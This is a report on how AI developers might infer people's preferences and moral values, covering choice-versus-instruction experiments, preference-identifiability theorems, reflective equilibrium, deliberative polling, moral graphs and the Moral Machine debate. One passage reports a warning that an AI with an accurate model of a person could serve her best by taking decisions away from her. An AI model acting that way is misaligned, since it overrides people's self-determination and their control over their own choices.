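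Participants could show up to four such reversals. Among those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the score by 4.1 points for the agent given the instructions but only 2.6 for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more reversals may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show up in their choices. That would support the argument about knowledge people can't put into words.

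People did not reliably know which method served them better. Excluding ties, only 56 percent chose the more accurate agent to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

All these choices were about money and risk, and they affected only the chooser. The experiment therefore can't show whether how people treat others is a better guide to their moral preferences than what they say is right.

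The scoring also assumes that choice is the right standard. A participant might write, "Always take the safe option, because I get carried away and regret it," and then gamble in the second round. An agent that predicted her lapse would score higher than one that obeyed her. This matters more for moral preferences, because people often adopt a moral principle to correct what they would otherwise do. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes her choices differ from her statements.

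### One act, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from her errors. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions the two produce together.

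Take the woman from the start of this report, who gave her brother a kidney. At least three explanations fit what she did:

| Explanation | Value of donating | Value of not donating | How she decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants to help him | +1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Donates |
| Anti-rational, wants to harm him | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Donates |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Donates regardless of value | Donates |

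Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. An observer can extend the first explanation to her whole life by giving +1 to everything she does and 0 to everything she doesn't do. The second explanation reverses the signs, and the third lists her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit perfectly. Even the first, extended this way, is a poor guide, because it implies that she wanted every lapse and accident.

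When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation of a person's behavior by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A program that assigns her the opposite of her true goal is about as short as one that assigns her the true goal, since it only has to reverse the sign twice, once in what she wants and once in how she decides. A program that assigns her no goal needs little more than a list of her actions.

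A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how she goes wrong. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to state how large this effect was and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity would tend to favor the wrong explanations. The proof shows that the strange explanations are simple, but the claim that the realistic one is more complex rests on informal arguments.

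The problem also arises when people act sensibly. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has strong cards that only one unlikely hand could beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Calling is sensible in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

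Nobody who watched the kidney donation would think the sister wanted her brother dead. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, which they can't have learned from observation alone. This result doesn't rule out learning from choices, but it means that a developer has to supply some of these assumptions and can't use the choices alone to check whether she picked the right ones.

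### What donating 70 percent of the time reveals

A milder version of the problem remains even if people generally do what they prefer and make only random errors. Suppose a man donates to charity on 70 percent of the occasions when someone asks him. With a separate term for consistency, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

P(donate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−consistency × strength))

*Strength* is how much he prefers donating to keeping the money, and *consistency* is how reliably he acts on his preferences. Setting the probability to 0.7 gives:

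consistency × strength = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

As Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out, choices identify only this product. Many different men would donate 70 percent of the time:

| Strength | Consistency | Product | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 10 | 0.85 | Barely prefers donating, but acts on it carefully |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | In between |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | Strongly prefers donating, but is often distracted or rushed |

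If consistency could be negative, −0.85 × −1 would also fit. This again describes the anti-rational man, who prefers to keep his money but usually doesn't.

The ambiguity matters little when software learns one person's trade-offs, as long as she is equally consistent in all her choices. Doubling her consistency and halving all her weights keeps the weights in the same proportion, so the same number of years of life still offsets one dependent when she chooses who gets a kidney.

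Comparing people is harder. If a woman donates 60 percent of the time, the product of her strength and consistency is about 0.41, lower than that of a man with a strength of 0.85 and a consistency of 1. But if her consistency is 0.1, her strength is 4.1, and she cares much more about donating than he does. Software that combines many people's preferences needs this information, but choices alone can't provide it. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where an observer can't tell a highly rational player with low stakes from a highly irrational one with high stakes. Assuming the wrong level of rationality systematically distorts the estimated rewards.

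Researchers often deal with this by convention. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common form of the model sets everyone's consistency to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires each person's weights to add up to 1, which lets researchers calculate consistency separately. This works mathematically, but developers who used these weights to compare people would be assuming that everyone has the same total amount of concern to divide among the things they care about, a substantial claim that no one has observed to be true.

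According to the survey, researchers can estimate consistency with a calibration task, in which they already know what the person is trying to achieve. For instance, a developer might pay people to pick the larger of two piles of coins, then count their mistakes. But someone who is careful with coins may be careless with questions about strangers, or the other way around.

Response times can also help identify preferences. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that when response times meet a certain condition, choices reveal preferences without any assumption about how errors in those choices are distributed. The method relies on the idea that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. That is plausible for snacks, but someone with a strong preference about donating a kidney might still take weeks to decide because so much is at stake.

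### Adding assumptions about error

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to accept that software needs assumptions about human error and try to find good ones. The most common assumption is that errors are random. This rules out both the anti-rational sister and the one with no goal, and it lets software infer a person's goal despite an occasional mistake.

But random error can't account for a mistake that a person usually makes. The formula above treats whatever someone does more than half the time as what she prefers. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit gives in to 95 of every 100 cravings. The formula gives a product of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 in favor of smoking, and the longer she struggles, the more certain that estimate becomes. For this reason, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers need richer models of human error.

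Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier software of this kind, which estimates a person's goals along with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. It could classify the smoker's cigarettes as lapses, but only because its designers decided in advance that giving in to temptation is an error. Such decisions are often disputed. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about choices much like the lottery reversals in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who corrects for these reversals may be fixing mistakes or overruling a legitimate dislike of risk.

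The stakes are higher for moral choices. If a woman walks past a beggar every morning, a developer has to decide whether she doesn't care or fails to live up to her own standards. The first assumption leads to a machine that ignores beggars, and the second to one that helps them. The result depends at least as much on the developer's view of human weakness as on what the woman does. A wrong view may also be hard to notice, since Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

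They also warn that a machine with an accurate model of what a person wants, and of how bad she is at getting it, can often serve her goals best by taking the decision away from her. Their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so it doesn't penalize this. Developers would have to add a separate rule to protect a person's freedom to make her own mistakes.

### Combining choices with statements

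The other reply is to use both kinds of evidence. If the smoker says she is trying to quit, her statement is a reason for software to treat her cigarettes as lapses. If the passport official explains that he needs money for school fees, a robot can help him with the fees. Russell's definition of behavior is broad enough to allow both kinds of evidence.

But the theorem applies to statements too, because speaking is also a behavior. An observer could explain the sister's "I love my brother" as the words of someone who hates him and always says the opposite of what would serve her. To use the statement, a developer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Most people would accept this assumption, which is more modest than a full theory of human error. But it is weakest on moral subjects, where people have the most reason to flatter themselves, and relying on it gives up some of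 the protection against faking that made it attractive to learn from choices.

Developers also have to decide what an agent should do when a person's choices conflict with their instructions. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent given the choices and an agent given the instructions made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When a single agent was given both and they conflicted, it followed the instructions 67 percent of the time when it ran on Claude, but only 49 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think this reflects how the two companies train their models, since Anthropic's method puts more emphasis on the goals that users state. Two people who supplied the same choices and instructions could therefore get different decisions depending on which company's model they used.

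## The case for considered judgment or argued principles instead

When people's survey answers conflict with what they do, a developer might reasonably refuse to follow either. One view is that AI systems should still serve people's preferences, but only after someone has corrected them for ignorance, haste and bias. Another is that developers need principles they can defend by argument, because even a fully corrected preference can be wrong. If a man still wants hospitals to refuse kidneys to foreigners after years of careful, well-informed thought, developers who hold the first view would count his wish along with everyone else's, while those who hold the second might give it no weight.

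### Revising principles and verdicts together

In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls outlined a method that philosophers now call *reflective equilibrium*. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021), Rawls started from judgments rather than gut reactions, specifically the judgments of people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake and try hard to overcome prejudice. Such a person compares her verdicts on particular cases with her general principles, revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. In the "wide" version, her verdicts and principles must also fit her background theories about the world.

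The woman who endorsed ranking kidney patients by waiting time then favored a mother over a childless man who had waited longer. She could amend her principle so that children count, but then a parent of four would outrank a parent of one, and childless patients would regularly wait longer. If she finds that unacceptable, she might limit the exception to parents who are raising young children alone, or she might withdraw her verdict about the mother. She has to decide whether she is more confident in her poll answer or her verdict after seeing what each implies.

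The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, objected that people's particular judgments probably come from religions they no longer follow, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or habits that once helped groups survive. On his view, making such judgments consistent would only make people's prejudices consistent. Thomas Scanlon has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method". He has a point, since anyone who rejects a judgment as prejudice presumably does so because it conflicts with something else she believes, which is already a step in that method.

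### What people would want if they knew more

Other philosophers correct preferences by imagining what a better-informed person would want. The economist John Harsanyi held that social policy should serve the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He excluded preferences that come from malice, envy or sadism.

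Peter Railton's version relies on what a person would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and rational. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The phrase "for her actual self" matters because someone who knew everything would have no use for a doctor's advice but would still want his uninformed self to get it.

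Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, agrees that informed preferences would avoid many errors, but points out that whoever applies the correction is no longer just observing what people want. And as David Hume argued, a person can know all the facts, reason well about how to achieve her aims, and still aim to harm herself or others. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would deal with some of these cases, but it is a moral judgment about which preferences deserve to count, so his approach already relies partly on the second view.

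Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to all of humanity, as a goal for a future AI far more intelligent than its makers. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded. The AI shouldn't count that wish as part of his volition.

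The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree, but it wouldn't decide by simple majority. A weak and confused preference among 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one among 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the prediction concerns people so changed that nobody today could understand them. For example, an 80 percent chance that these successors will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow, is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

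He soon decided that such rules belonged to one possible future and not necessarily to the starting design. The AI would first find out what humanity wants, which might be to replace the whole procedure.

### Screening the public's answers

Savulescu and colleagues adapted reflective equilibrium for governments that must regulate a new technology people disagree about, using self-driving cars as their example. Officials would first discard any of the public's survey answers that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represented the population. A group that could include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens would then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and existing guidelines. A preference gains weight as more theories support it, and public opinion matters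 most where the theories conflict.

Unlike Rawls's thinker, this group doesn't keep adjusting its theories until everything fits. It only has to produce a policy that it can justify.

A preference for saving one's own ethnic group fails this test, however popular it is, because every major theory gives people equal standing in some sense. Age is a harder case. A utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, has a reason to save a child with 70 years ahead of her rather than a man with 10. A follower of Kant may answer that both have the same dignity, regardless of how long they have left.

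Savulescu and colleagues argue against relying on moral theories alone, because the theories disagree about exactly the cases that matter. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one, utilitarians would divert it and some of their opponents would not. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six the same chance of survival. Ignoring the public would also risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", since the theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose judgments, like the public's, shift with the framing of a case.

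They would also give more weight to what people do than to what they say. In one survey, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of women who receive that diagnosis do. But women who strongly oppose abortion may be less likely to seek a diagnosis, so the two figures probably describe different groups. Even if the same women changed their minds, some may have done so because they expected too little help raising the child. Their choice would then show what they felt able to do, which isn't necessarily what they thought was right.

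Another problem with screening is that someone has to decide which influences on an answer are distortions, which may already require a moral view. Savulescu and colleagues reply that officials can detect many distortions without one. If a person answers differently when only the wording changes, she has contradicted herself, whatever the right answer is. This test works for wording, but it doesn't show whether a stable preference for saving children is a bias or an insight.

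### Having people do the reflecting

In a *deliberative poll*, members of the public do the reflecting themselves. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Organizers survey a random sample of the population and invite the respondents to a meeting that often lasts a weekend. Participants read briefing materials that set out the main arguments on each side, discuss them in small moderated groups, and question experts. Then they answer the same survey again. If support for ranking kidney patients by waiting time alone fell from 60 to 45 percent, the organizers would treat the 45 percent as an estimate of what the whole public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and discuss. They can also survey a control group that doesn't attend, to check whether opinion shifted for an unrelated reason, such as a news story.

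This lets researchers partly observe considered preferences. But the rest of the public hasn't been to the meeting. A carmaker that wants to know whether drivers will boycott its cars should ask people who haven't read a briefing, because most of its customers won't have read one.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a cheaper method with 500 Americans, matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. Each picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old to do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

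The researchers designed the interview to get past slogans. If a participant began with "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about a choice they had made, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then summarized their answers on a *values card*, a short list of things to look for when choosing, such as ways to help the girl decide for herself without pushing an agenda. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, it would include the intimacy the place allows but not whether it is open. Of the participants, 97 percent produced a card.

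Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers defined a wiser value as one that clarified what was important about the old value, or balanced it with something else that mattered, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, and each arrow applied to a specific context, such as advising someone in distress.

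To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Each value passes part of its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose three minor values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. Give each value 1 point and let it pass on 85 percent of its total, the usual setting:

score of A = 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55

score of D = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02

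D ranks first, although A won three comparisons and D won only one. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this ranking to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. The method assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. They found support for this assumption over a single step but say it needs more research.

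They hoped that this ranking would bring out the views of people with relevant experience, without anyone choosing the experts in advance. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more participants' judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22 percent of the 60 conversations.

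On questions as divisive as abortion, about 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. About as many thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position, even after seeing one that others had judged wiser.

It doesn't show that the winning values are wiser, though. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the storytelling may have swayed participants. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to have GPT-4 write every story in both directions and count how often people approve of both. The researchers also hadn't yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so they didn't know whether people would like the result.

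### The trouble with corrected preferences

Nobody can check an estimate of a considered preference against the preference itself. Yudkowsky concedes that a person's volition can't be observed directly. If two developers predict different considered preferences for the same public, neither can prove the other wrong. He also warns that in everyday life people shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because they predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky relaxes this rule only for a hypothetical AI much better at prediction than any human. His warning applies to the people who now write rules for chatbots, because they have only ordinary human ability to predict what others would want.

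Reflection may also lead to more than one considered preference. The woman with the kidney dilemma could reach a consistent view by changing her principle or by changing her verdict, and her choice may depend on which she thought about first. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments. They also accept that people with different starting points are unlikely to reach the same equilibrium, which is one reason they look for an acceptable policy instead of a shared theory.

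Experience makes this problem harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, distinguishes learning from changes in what a person values. If someone stops wanting milk because she learns that it makes her ill, her new preference is better informed. But suppose a young man could become either a soldier or a nurse, and each career would give him different settled convictions about when killing is justified. Neither future self would necessarily be better informed. A machine told to serve his considered preference would have to choose between them, and it might influence which one he becomes.

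Someone also has to run the process and make choices that could affect the result. In a deliberative poll, the organizers choose the briefing materials and the moderators. Savulescu and colleagues' procedure requires someone to decide which theories to consult, and they prefer those that moral philosophers take seriously to those that are merely popular, although they want some balance between the two. Yudkowsky says that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, but he admits that they must choose the first definition of volition. It is unclear whether different definitions would lead to the same result.

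These objections are serious, but researchers can test how much they matter in a given case. They could hold several deliberative polls on the same question with different briefings, moderators and orders of discussion. If participants reached the same conclusion in every poll, these choices would matter little. If they didn't, a developer would know that the "considered" view depended partly on how the organizers ran the poll.

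### From what people think to what is right

A supporter of the second view would question whether agreement among all polls makes a conclusion right. The argument goes back to Hume, who observed that writers often slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. Gabriel applies it to AI, arguing that people may be mistaken in what they do and believe, so developers can't make a machine ethical merely by having it learn from people's existing choices.

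Take this inference:

1. Most people would spare a child over an old man.
2. Therefore, cars should spare the child.

Concluding from a survey that cars should act a certain way requires another premise, such as "cars should do what most people prefer". No survey can establish that premise, because it is a moral claim. History gives reasons to doubt it, since large majorities once accepted the subordination of women and the persecution of heretics. The premise is still needed if we consider what people would prefer after careful reflection, because that is also a fact about people.

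The is-ought argument only requires people who rely on surveys to state and defend their moral premise; it doesn't make surveys irrelevant. Bonnefon and colleagues' case for surveys, for example, rests on the premise that it is better if fewer people die on the roads.

Awad and colleagues did not propose to program the Moral Machine's results into cars, but some philosophers criticized the project as if they had. John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, called the work "useless" and found it "outrageous in the extreme" that individual preference might decide whom a car spares and whom it kills. He is right that a preference for saving executives over homeless people is no reason to build that preference into a car. But even a bad preference can be useful to know about if officials have to explain why they are overruling it.

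According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Hubert Etienne argues in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* that this kind of research produces unreliable results and doesn't advance ethical debate, and that machines making morally significant decisions would do society more harm than good. If the last claim is correct, a better survey wouldn't help, because machines shouldn't be making such decisions at all.

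*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects that the experiment turns a judgment about what one driver should do into a rule for every vehicle. A driver who swerves toward the less athletic of two pedestrians makes one terrible choice, but if every car followed the same rule, unfit people would knowingly face extra risk on every street for the rest of their lives. A visitor who judges 13 separate crashes never has to consider that. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that misusing dilemmas in machine ethics could have catastrophic consequences, but it also argues that they have appropriate uses. One such use might be to expose a conflict between principles, which people then have to resolve by argument.

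### Standards that fit the job

If opinion doesn't settle what a machine should do, developers need another source of standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose taking them from the machine's social role, so that a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road and a general-purpose chatbot should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

They argue that developers already do something like this, though they don't describe it that way. When companies pay people to compare chatbot replies, they usually ask which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who dislikes poetry can still recognize the better poem. She is judging how well the reply meets a standard, which needn't show what she wants for herself. On this account, the standard is the target, and preference data is useful as evidence of what it requires.

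Their good assistant doesn't assume that what a user wants in one setting carries over to another. When she faces a hard choice in which neither option is clearly better, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know the answer. It lets her values change over time without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help her harm other people, whatever she prefers.

The woman who gave her brother a kidney acted as a sister, but a program that ranks patients has the role of a public official, who may not favor relatives. This difference in roles explains, as preferences alone can't, why her conduct doesn't conflict with the impartial rule.

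However, people disagree about what a role requires. In Li's hospital example, nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speak up for her, while doctors may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A medical chatbot would have to combine the two somehow. Traditional roles can also be unjust. An engineer who asked in 1950 what made a good secretary would have heard a good deal of sexism along with useful advice.

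Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of system. They don't think every voice must always count equally. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. That settles what most users would enjoy, but the writers may deserve a veto over whether the chatbot should do it. Similarly, if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, developers may do better to ask the people it targets, who are likely to know more about the harm.

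When real negotiation is impractical, they suggest using standards that people would agree on. This saves time, but it has the same problem as considered preferences, because nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement either.

### Germany's rule on age

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving had to choose between opinion and principle when it published what Awad and colleagues described as the first official guidance on how self-driving cars should make ethical choices. Its rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, which the Moral Machine's visitors also favored. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, and the visitors strongly preferred to spare the young.

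German law offers an argument for the ban. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. It held that human life has equal protection regardless of how long a person has left to live. On that principle, a car's software may not give less weight to the life of a man of 70 than to that of a girl of 10 because he has fewer years ahead, however many people would prefer to save the girl.

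Those who want to correct preferences would judge the rule on age by first asking whether the preference for the young survives screening. The evidence is mixed, because most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it as an option. Ethical theories are divided too. Savulescu and colleagues would normally give public opinion more weight when theories conflict, but here public opinion is unclear. The rule agrees with one measure of it and conflicts with another.

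In this case a principle has a practical advantage, since it gives engineers an instruction when the survey results conflict. But someone who thinks each person deserves a fair share of life could also argue on principle for saving the girl, who has had only 10 years, over the man, who has had 70. An appointed commission chose between these arguments, not German voters.

### Who gets to choose the principles

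Gabriel considers several things an AI could follow, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and a person's objective interests, and finds each insufficient alone. Even serving a person's interests isn't enough, because stealing may be in her interest even though she has no right to steal. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles, which can leave people free to direct it within limits, but he must then address whose principles to use.

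Gabriel's answer begins with Rawls's point that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and that evidence and argument won't bring them all to agree. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it. If she built it into a powerful AI anyway, she would be imposing her values on people who reject them. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, whether or not anyone knows the true ones. He discusses three candidates, and the German rule is a good test of each.

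One approach is to look for principles that people with different worldviews already share. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which people defend on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. But the more widely people accept a right, the less specific it tends to be. Nearly everyone agrees that a person has a right not to suffer violence, but in an unavoidable crash the girl and the man both have that right, so it doesn't settle what the car should do. Published AI principles have the same weakness. A review of 84 documents found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but also large differences over what they mean. Most of the documents came from richer countries, with little involvement from Africa and South America.

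Another is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose without knowing who they are. Suppose the girl and the man would each otherwise live to 80. Someone with an even chance of being either loses an average of 5 years if the car spares the girl (half of 10) and 35 if it spares the man (half of 70). A person who wants to live as long as possible will therefore choose to spare the girl. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might give priority to the worst off, but that could also favor the girl, because dying at 10 is worse than dying at 70. Someone who cared more about never having a lower status in old age could still prefer the German rule. The veil makes the choice fair between the two people but doesn't determine which of these concerns should take priority, so the moral disagreement it was meant to avoid remains.

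The last candidate is to combine people's views, ideally through public discussion and a vote. A vote shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which makes the principle more legitimate than one they merely would or should endorse. But the result may depend on the options on the ballot. The young would probably win if voters had to choose between the young and the old, but the German rule might win if equal treatment were an option. Gabriel recognizes that deciding who may vote, and how, raises the same problem. He doesn't expect a perfect system, but he wants people to keep improving the imperfect ones.

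A critic could add that fairness is itself a moral value. Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, and a believer in a strict religious hierarchy may deny this. His approach therefore still needs argued principles, though fewer, and ones that more people accept. It also doesn't guarantee good results. Gabriel notes that past societies accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present.

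His argument does give public opinion a different role. People's agreement matters because they have to live under the rules, even if their opinions were a poor guide to what is right. But he also wants a principle to be stable, meaning that people still endorse it after they have seen it in practice, not only on the day of a survey. People would have to keep endorsing the German rule, for example, after a car that ignores age kills a child.

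## Whether moral answers predict moral conduct

If people generally did what they said they would do, developers could ignore much of this dispute, because survey answers and behavior would give them about the same target. Psychologists can't stage a fatal crash or withhold a kidney to test this, so they use smaller harms, such as an electric shock, a missed meal or a lost dollar. The gaps between answers and conduct were large in some experiments and small in others, and they weren't all in the same direction.

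### Paying to spare a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, set people's reluctance to hurt others against their wish for money. They gave each of 20 participants in Cambridge, England, a £20 note. A second volunteer, in another room, was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and spending the full £1 canceled it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to 10, so a participant could take home as much as £200.

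To make the setup convincing, the researchers had each participant meet the other volunteer, who was secretly working for them, and feel a mild shock herself. The participant then watched a recording, presented as live video, of the volunteer's hand reacting to real shocks. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the setup.

When the shocks were real, participants kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7 percent said they would keep any money. When the researchers described the task to 88 others, 74 percent predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

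A second study suggests that real money alone does not explain why people acted more selfishly in the real version. The researchers tested three imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. One group read a longer description, and another made all 20 decisions on a computer. A third group, of 15 people, also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, so their session lacked only the money, the shocks and the video. Participants kept more imaginary money at each step, and the third group kept about as much as people with real money had.

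Those 15 people had nothing to gain, so much of the original gap probably came from how the question was asked rather than from the stakes. Readers of the short description had to say whether they would give up their £20 to stop the shocks. In the real task, people could give up a little money 20 times, and they spent an average of 37 pence per shock. They had also felt a sample shock, which they rated 3.25 on a scale from 1 (no pain) to 10 (extreme pain), although the volunteer's shocks could be stronger.

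### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) removed self-interest from the choice. Students at Ghent University in Belgium entered a lab where a shock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The machine never actually delivered a shock.

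Eighty-four percent of the 192 students who faced the cages pressed the button, while 66 percent of the 83 who only read about the situation said they would. Researchers can measure this gap without taking a moral position, but they need one to judge whether it reflects well on the students or amounts to hypocrisy. A utilitarian would say that the students behaved better than their answers suggested, because more of them chose the lesser harm. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt one creature to spare others would say that they behaved worse.

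The experiment also tested whether answers predicted who would press the button. One or two weeks before seeing the cages, the students had rated 10 imaginary dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. Among students who only imagined the mice, those who approved of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press. Approval didn't significantly predict who pressed among students who faced real mice, but those who approved decided faster and felt less doubt and discomfort.

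Many students suspected a trick. On average, they put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent. Only 12 were certain that none would, and the results held without them. Most students also felt very uncomfortable. Still, someone who thinks there is an even chance of a bluff isn't quite facing a real harm.

Other psychologists criticized the analysis. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a significant link in one group and no significant link in another doesn't show that the two links differ. The published figures allow a rough check. For a given rise in approval of sacrifice, the odds of pressing rose by a factor of 2.14 among students who imagined the mice and 1.35 among those who faced them. Statisticians compare such factors by their logarithms, and dividing each logarithm by its published test statistic gives its standard error:

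imagined: ln(2.14) ≈ 0.76, with standard error 0.76 / 2.17 ≈ 0.35

real: ln(1.35) ≈ 0.30, with standard error 0.30 / 0.83 ≈ 0.36

difference: 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46, with standard error √(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.50

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one is slightly smaller than its standard error. Evans and Brandt's test also found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment couldn't settle the matter, because it had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference, but they maintained that the data lean toward a weaker link in real life.

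Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, questioned whether the link was missing. The students had rated sacrificing and refusing to sacrifice on separate scales. A choice between the two presumably depends on how much a person prefers one to the other, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference came close to predicting who pressed the button (p = 0.077, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and in a further analysis they found no evidence that the link was zero.

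Bostyn and Roets objected that the subtraction discards information, because a student who gives both options the top rating gets the same score as one who gives both the lowest. They added that it hardly matters whether the link is absent or small. That is fair if the question is whether answers to dilemmas can substitute for behavior. But the original paper said that the answers "are not predictive" of behavior, a stronger claim than its data support.

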